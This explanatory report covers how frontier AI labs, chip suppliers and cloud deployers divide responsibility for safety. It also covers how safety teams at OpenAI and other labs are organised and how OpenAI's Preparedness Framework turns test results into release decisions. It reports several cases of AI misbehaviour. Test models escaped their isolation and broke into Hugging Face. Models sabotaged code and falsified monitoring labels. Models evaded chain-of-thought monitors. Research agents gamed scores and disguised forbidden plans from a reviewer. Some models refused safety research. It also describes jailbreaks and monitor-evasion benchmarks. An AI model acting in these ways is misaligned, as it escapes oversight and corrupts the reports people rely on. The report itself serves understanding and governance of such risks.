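# Safety researchers inside frontier AI labs, and how the AI industry divides responsibility for safety

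## Who makes, supplies and sells frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its Google DeepMind division. These labs employ safety researchers to find, measure and reduce the harm a model could do. The labs rely on other companies for chips, often for data centres, and for many of the products through which people use the models.

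In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart this network using more than 13,000 news reports, press releases and company posts dated November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. After filtering, the map included 4,520 organisations. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best connected, and the top tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the ties between companies. The map is densest around the labs because the search started from 36 model providers. It also counts reported relationships regardless of their monetary value, and weighting them by revenue would probably make the industry look even more concentrated.

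### Four roles

Model builders and safety researchers are two of the roles inside the lab that matter for safety. Model builders are the research, engineering and product staff who train a model and prepare it for use, though the term can also mean the whole lab when comparing it with other firms. Safety researchers work alongside these staff, testing and restraining the models they build.

The other two are usually outside the lab. Hardware enablers design, make or supply the chips and data-centre equipment used to train and run models. Platform deployers give other people access to a model, either by hosting it on a cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet, or by building it into a product. A cloud company can be both. It is a hardware enabler when it rents machines to a lab for training, and a platform deployer when it sells its own customers access to the finished model.

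| Role | What it controls | What it can see of the model's behaviour | What it earns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | The safety tests and part of the design of the protections; seldom the release itself | Unreleased versions, including some with protections switched off | A salary from the lab, usually with shares in it |
| Model builders | Training data and methods, the finished model, the terms of access | The whole of training, and much of the traffic on the lab's own services | Subscriptions and usage fees |
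| Hardware enablers | Who gets chips and machines, how many and when | Very little beyond the load on the machines | Chip sales and rent |
| Platform deployers | Which models they offer, to whom, and with what instructions and tools | Their own customers' use; little of the training or the failed tests | Cloud fees and product sales |

Knowledge of a model and control over it are divided among the firms that build, supply and deploy it and the people who use it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the people and firms involved, places user-facing providers at the boundary with the public, where they heavily influence how people interpret and use a model, but notes that they depend on model and infrastructure providers behind the scenes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that deployers adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs, yet are often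 smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The point about size fits a hospital software firm better than it fits Microsoft or Amazon, but even a very large company that hosts another company's model did not train it. Users know best what they want the system for, but may know nothing of failures that someone further up the supply chain has found.

### From chip order to finished product

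Claude is a convenient example because Anthropic had to describe its suppliers when it filed to go public in October 2026.

The AI supply chain begins with chips. Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Chip designers generally outsource manufacturing, above all to TSMC in Taiwan, which Cen and colleagues rank as the furthest upstream of the well-documented suppliers. A designer can refuse an order, a manufacturer can ration its capacity, and a government can forbid the sale. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia got government permission to sell its H200 processor in China.

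The next stage is the data centre, where nobody is judging how a model behaves because the model doesn't exist yet. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Any of these suppliers could turn down a contract or put its own needs first, a risk that Anthropic names in its prospectus. Public authorities can also constrain data centres through land, power and pollution rules. The lab xAI, for example, agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027.

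The model builders then begin pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the predictions better. The resulting system can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This makes the model far more useful, but it can also teach bad habits if the scoring rewards something the builders did not intend. The lab's management can halt either stage. A cloud provider could in principle cut off the machines, but it would know almost nothing about what was happening in the training and might be in breach of contract.

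Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Safety researchers run capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab has said it will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that detect misuse), monitoring what it does, and limiting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once these are in place. A lab's safety framework is the published policy that specifies which safeguards each threshold requires and who makes the decisions.

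A model can do damage before anyone outside the lab has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models, with safeguards reduced to show the models' full strength. No other organisation was in a position to prevent the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

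The same is largely true of internal deployment, when the lab's own staff and systems use a model, often before any customer does. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. External deployment, which makes the model available to customers or the public, gets the most attention. Before this step, the lab decides whether to deploy the model, deploy it with limits, delay it or withhold it. OpenAI chose limits for GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern about what attackers could do with it. When a lab releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

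After a model is released, more companies can intervene. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude to their cloud customers, and each could stop offering it or cut off a customer who abuses it. Finished products come further down the supply chain. Claude Tag, for example, is an assistant that works inside Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. Salesforce could remove it from Slack, an employer could decline to switch it on, and Anthropic could withdraw the model it runs on.

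Several firms can stop a frontier model at the start of the supply chain, and several can at the end. Between pretraining and internal deployment, mostly only the lab can, and this is when evidence of a new model's dangers first appears.

Some companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable machines can download and run them. A cloud provider can still refuse to host a copy, but the lab cannot recall the copies that others already hold, and users can remove many of the safeguards.

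### Firms that hold several roles

Most of the largest firms do more than one job in the chain above. Google designs chips, trains Gemini, runs a cloud and sells products to over a billion people. It is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, a rival lab. Fortune (2026) put its stake at roughly 14% in June, with a contractual ceiling of 15%, and reported that Google had committed to invest up to $40 billion more. Of that, $30 billion depends on milestones, and Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie this money to revenue targets. The chip supplier Broadcom is also a lender through the notes in Rijo's title, which finance Anthropic's chips.

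Amazon makes Trainium chips, runs the largest cloud and trains its own models. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its stake in that company at 12%. It has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. The investment was part of a $110 billion round that OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February, with Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank contributing $30 billion each. Much of Amazon's money will return to it through OpenAI's cloud purchases. OpenAI had already promised to buy $38 billion of Amazon's cloud services, and it added another $100 billion over eight years on the day of the announcement, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) reported.

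Microsoft hosts other labs' models, builds them into its office software and trains some of its own. It has also invested in both of the leading independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic for the quarter to June 2026. Its stake in OpenAI is much larger, at about 25%. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, nearly twice the $13 billion it has committed to invest in the company. SpaceX also both owns a lab and supplies a competing one. It bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, and a few months later it was renting Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

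Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing. According to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. All three are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing data centres through other partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, but it still depends on outside landlords.

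These ties affect safety mainly through money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. A delayed model brings in no revenue, and the lab must still pay those bills. Anyone arguing for a delay is therefore arguing against a known and very large cost, though this doesn't prove that a lab will release a model it believes is unsafe.

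Big investors have less direct power than their stakes suggest, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The company's "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights. A partner with only those shares cannot vote to speed up or delay a model's release, but it can still bargain over chips, prices and the next round of funding.

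Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility and liability fragment when so many parties contribute to one product. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This division works well enough for a stolen password or an unguarded server. It is harder to apply to a fault that arose in training, was missed by the lab's tests, and caused harm in another company's product, under instructions the lab never saw. Such cases raise the questions of who is responsible when several firms could each have prevented the harm, and whether safety researchers who find evidence of danger inside the lab, where it first appears, can change the decision to release the model.

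## What safety researchers in a lab do, and where their teams sit

Safety researchers in a frontier lab do several different jobs. Some train the model to behave well, others attack it, and others write software that monitors it at work. Whether they can affect a release depends partly on when they find a fault, since one found halfway through training is usually easier to fix than one found just before launch. It also depends on whom they report to, which OpenAI has changed several times.

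### The main kinds of work

| Work | When it enters development | What it produces | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | After pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning | A better-behaved version of the model | Whether a version is good enough to carry forward |
| Capability evaluations | On intermediate versions, then on the near-final one | Scores on dangerous tasks | Which safeguards the model needs |
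| Interpretability | Any time after there is a trained network to study | Evidence about what happens inside the model | How far to trust the other tests |
| Misuse classifiers | Built before release, updated for as long as the model is in use | A filter on requests and answers | Whether release with the filter is acceptable |
| Red-teaming | When a near-final model and its safeguards exist | Working attacks and examples of bad behaviour | What to fix before release |
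| Monitoring | From the first internal deployment | Alerts and records of what the model did | Whether to pause access or retrain |

Alignment training tries to make a model behave as its developers intend. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the main model then trains with that prediction as its score. This work has many side effects. A model trained to be wary of dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones, and fixing one fault can make another worse. To limit such effects, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, rejected training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 if it significantly worsened any of ten faults, increased needless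 refusals, or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tools, time and repeated attempts at a task such as breaking into a simulated network. They often reduce its safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Even then, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because better tools or instructions might have raised the score. Capability evaluations feed into the lab's safety framework more directly than any other kind of safety work.

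Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to work out how it arrives at its output. Arditi and colleagues (2024), for instance, found that refusal in the chat models they examined depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. Removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. Some of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study instead edited this direction to protect a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals.

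Interpretability usually affects a release indirectly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A result like that makes a good score on an alignment test weaker evidence of how the model will behave outside testing.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described one way to build misuse classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote down which content to allow and which to forbid, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on the examples. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and led to slightly more refusals of ordinary requests, so a safety team that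 wants a classifier is asking the product team to accept these drawbacks.

Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards as a hostile user would. Anthropic opened a demonstration of those same classifiers to the public in February 2025, and four people got answers to all eight of its forbidden questions. Red-teamers also look for harm that a model does without a malicious user prompting it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for AI monitoring. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in ordinary use, which a manager deciding on a launch will probably want to know.

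Monitoring starts when people, normally the lab's own staff, begin using a model for real work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. The monitoring was very useful, but the developers learned what to test for only after the model was in use.

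Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers told them to. The risk seemed mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI saw no evidence of models hiding one line of reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra was also less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A single safety score would hide the fact that the model behaved better but was potentially harder to monitor.

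One person often does several of these jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the work they did before OpenAI dismissed them in 2026. Korbak helped look for the cause of the drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, and was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, which test how a model is inclined to behave rather than what it can do. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can bring together the other kinds of work in a form that a decision-maker can accept or reject.

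### A separate team, or staff inside research

A lab can give safety its own department, with its own head and budget, or place safety researchers among the people who train the models. A separate department can spend years on a problem that no current product has. Its staff can criticise a model without going through the manager whose deadline their criticism threatens. But the department may hear about a design choice months late, and model builders may ignore methods they did not help develop.

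Safety researchers inside a training team see problems earlier and have a better chance of getting a fix adopted. But their manager also has a model to ship, and may be tempted to move everyone to launch work as the release approaches. The researchers can still object, but their objection inconveniences the manager who hears it.

OpenAI has tried both arrangements. Its history is useful evidence, but the effects of each arrangement are hard to isolate because the company was also growing very fast and changing its leaders and products.

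In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Jan Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. That amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips, but it would still have been enormous for safety research. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it.

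Leike resigned that month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his statement that safety culture had lost out to product work. The team dissolved about ten months into its planned four years. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2024) published his figures with a company statement defending its safety record. This is one critic's estimate, and it leaves out people working on nearer-term harms, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's whole safety staff.

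The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team broke up when Brundage left in October 2024. Its economic research went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI had set up another team, Mission Alignment, the month before. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company broke up the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Mission Alignment resembled Superalignment mainly in name, though Gizmodo took it for the apparent successor. Superalignment was a technical research team that had been promised computing power, while Mission Alignment existed to promote OpenAI's stated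 mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Closing a seven-person team with that purpose probably had little effect on how models are tested.

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 affected testing more directly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had overseen work including model alignment and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain is interim head of safety systems under her. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead.

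Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for the reorganization in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He said that safety work should be part of frontier-model development, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also said that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The second reason can be read less favourably, since a lab that cannot coordinate its safety work at the current pace could also slow down. Gizmodo fairly points out that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI merged the teams to trim safety procedures. Glaese was already head of alignment, so the company did not hand safety to someone from the product side.

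A sharper dispute followed over Preparedness, the team OpenAI created in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), relaying the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate owners for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock-market flotation.

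OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The company says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe specialists working on separate dangers, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. This matters in practice because a model may be moderately worrying in several areas at once, and someone needs the time and standing to put the results together. According to OpenAI, that is Jain's job, while the Financial Times reports that the group that used to do it no longer exists. Calcalist lists AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, which is misleading because Preparedness is older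 than Mission Alignment and was much more directly involved in testing.

All this happened within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. It also cited a Wired report that the alignment teams for the company's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. The people investigating a serious failure were therefore getting new managers during the investigation, though this doesn't prove that the tests got worse.

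OpenAI's record suggests that a named team is not a reliable safeguard. Its Superalignment team had famous leaders, a published deadline and a public promise of resources, and it lasted less than a year. But closing a team does not necessarily end its work. In 2026, OpenAI was still running evaluations and monitors and publishing unflattering results from them. Budgets and reporting lines would be more informative than team names, but OpenAI has published little about either.

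### How other labs arrange it

Anthropic divides the work among several groups, including ones for alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and product safeguards. Leike went there after leaving OpenAI. The alignment researchers' recent projects include SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors, and a way of pretraining a model so that its builders can switch dangerous knowledge on or off. The second project works only if model builders cooperate from the start of training. Anthropic also brings in outside researchers through a fellowship programme, which produced both studies of automated research described below.

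Google DeepMind has combined the two arrangements. In August 2024 Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company described its AGI safety and alignment team, which had one group working on alignment and interpretability and another on dangerous-capability evaluations. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. A separate team handled safety training for the Gemini models then in use, and both teams belonged to a single safety organisation under Anca Dragan. This structure gave long-term research some protection from product deadlines while other safety staff worked close to the product.

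Meta went further towards placing safety staff in product work. It broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. In 2025 it gathered its AI development into Meta Superintelligence Labs. In its risk framework of August 2025, xAI proposed making an individual "risk owner" responsible for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This resembles OpenAI's division by subject, and it has the same weakness if no one is responsible for the risks as a whole. Neither Meta nor xAI has disclosed enough about staffing or computing to compare its safety effort with those of the other three companies.

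### The objection that safety work speeds development

Some critics think how a lab arranges its safety teams hardly matters, because the work itself helps the lab build dangerous systems sooner. Customers want a model that follows instructions, tells the truth and doesn't embarrass them. Alignment research supplies these qualities, so the lab sells more, and the revenue pays for the chips to train a stronger model. A respected safety team also improves the company's reputation and attracts talented people who would otherwise stay away.

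RLHF is the main historical example. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. They were working on the safety problem of how to give a machine goals that are hard to specify. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not received this training. OpenAI used much the same technique for ChatGPT later that year, and a commercial race followed.

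RLHF almost certainly made language models easier to sell, but it is less clear how much sooner popular chatbots arrived because of it. The underlying models already existed in 2022, and simpler training on examples of good answers has part of the same effect, so another company might have released a popular chatbot within a year or two anyway. People who think those years were valuable will judge this differently from people who think safety researchers needed capable models to study before they could make much progress.

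Ren and colleagues approached the problem statistically in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. This combination, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation, served as a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each of a range of safety benchmarks.

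The correlation with general capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A lab could therefore improve on both by training a more capable model. The correlation was only about 0.2 for one measure of calibration, meaning whether a model is as sure of its answers as it should be. It was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, because more capable models have more of this knowledge and are less safe in that respect.

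Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability. That is good advice for choosing benchmarks, but it answers only part of the objection. The correlations compare different models, so they don't show how applying a particular safety method changes a model's capability. A method such as RLHF can also speed up the industry without raising scores on any test of knowledge, by making a model's existing ability easier to use.

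People who favour working inside labs argue that safety researchers there can study models that outsiders cannot reach, with far more computing than a university has, and that a method that works may go into the next model within months. They also argue that if a researcher turned the job down, the lab would probably hire someone less worried about the risks. A Lawfare article discussing the 2024 departures from OpenAI said that a lab is arguably the best place for anyone who hopes to raise the alarm when a truly dangerous system arrives. Korbak and colleagues likewise write that safety staff see the risks first.

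These replies depend on the researchers keeping both their independence and their jobs. Salaries, shares and colleagues who are excited about the product may all change what a person thinks is dangerous. Useful ideas also begin outside the labs. AI control, the design of precautions that should hold even if the model is trying to defeat them, came largely from the non-profit Redwood Research, and the labs took it up later.

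The objection applies much better to some kinds of work than to others. Alignment training improves the product, so the lab would do a good deal of it even without a safety team. Capability evaluations take staff time and can only produce reasons for delay or for more safeguards. Classifiers can speed up a release if the lab's framework forbids releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards, because the lab can release the model once the classifiers are good enough. The safety researchers may also be making that release acceptably safe, but this depends on how well the safeguards work, not on whether the lab benefits commercially.

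### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents now do some of this research themselves. Chen and colleagues tested how well agents handle ten failures that are already easy to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), power seeking and invented facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open-weight model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents started from a literature survey prepared by other agents. Each then proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and posted the score for the others to read. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

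The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions closed, found by multiplying the fractions together and taking the corresponding root. The mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving on some benchmarks if it made no progress on another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

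The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the usefulness of the results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how well a method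 works. More surprisingly, starting from a human idea made no clear difference when 30 runs were given one and another 30 chose their own direction.

The agents also cheated occasionally, and a monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might do worse against agents that did.

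In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, and no one tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

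Automating research is harder when the results can't be easily measured. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could fail even if the agents are honest and appear to find a solution. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a safety argument is complete, and people are bad at checking them. Agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving the lab confident in a misaligned model.

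In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models would deliberately sabotage safety research by placing four frontier models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI lab. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with some of the research. Researchers can see a refusal, whereas they would not see the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

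Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured one of the fuzzy tasks, deciding which research is worth doing. They took 93 proposals written by people for Anthropic's fellowship programme, used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the questions behind them, added some questions of their own, and had the model write new proposals in response. Experienced safety researchers rated these from one to five. Four researchers considered each question separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

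The human results show how difficult the task is. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% only on the final, carefully selected pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

The best AI model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result may be partly luck. The results of nearly all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including some models that lead on general tests of agents' ability. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig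 and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it and too little to how good the research is. They expect future models to narrow the gap.

If agents can run experiments for a few dollars an hour, a safety team's output will depend less on its headcount and more on how much computing the lab gives it, so promises of computing like the one made to Superalignment will matter more. People still have to decide what the agents should work on, because an agent cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that nobody had thought to measure until its staff saw them happen.

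## How a safety finding reaches the people who decide on release

Safety researchers in a frontier lab rarely decide whether to release a model. They write up their findings, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. Labs describe this procedure in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's is a useful example because it states who acts at each step and whose advice management can ignore.

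OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy from December 2023. It was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though the company had promised a revision the month before. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent.

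OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 revision of its safety framework, a change Fortune reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

### OpenAI's path from test to decision

The process starts with automated tests of every covered model before deployment. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and treat its score as a lower bound on the model's capability. The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. They also cover an agent that only OpenAI's staff will use, if it is a big enough advance, and any change to an existing model that makes earlier reports outdated, such as letting customers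 retrain it.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It weighs how good the tests were as well as the scores. This discretion would let the group explain away a bad score, but it also gives the group room to be cautious. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced tighter controls on Astra because the company could not rule out that the model was at Critical.

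If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which this deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads the two reports together and can reach one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it recommends deployment.
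2. It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and it recommends other deployment conditions, or more or better safeguards, that would be enough.

None of these is a plain recommendation not to release. The group can come close by asking for a safeguard that nobody has built yet, but OpenAI also wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

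The recommendation then goes to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. It also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and members, and chooses whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

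That clause is defensible. Without it, a committee could block a launch by never finishing its review, a veto nobody meant to give it, and one named executive is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the clause makes no exception for a review that is slow because the evidence is worrying. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the labs, recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group.

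If leadership overrode the group's recommendation, there would be an internal record. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes its own reasoning for the decision, but it has not promised to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that leadership had rejected it.

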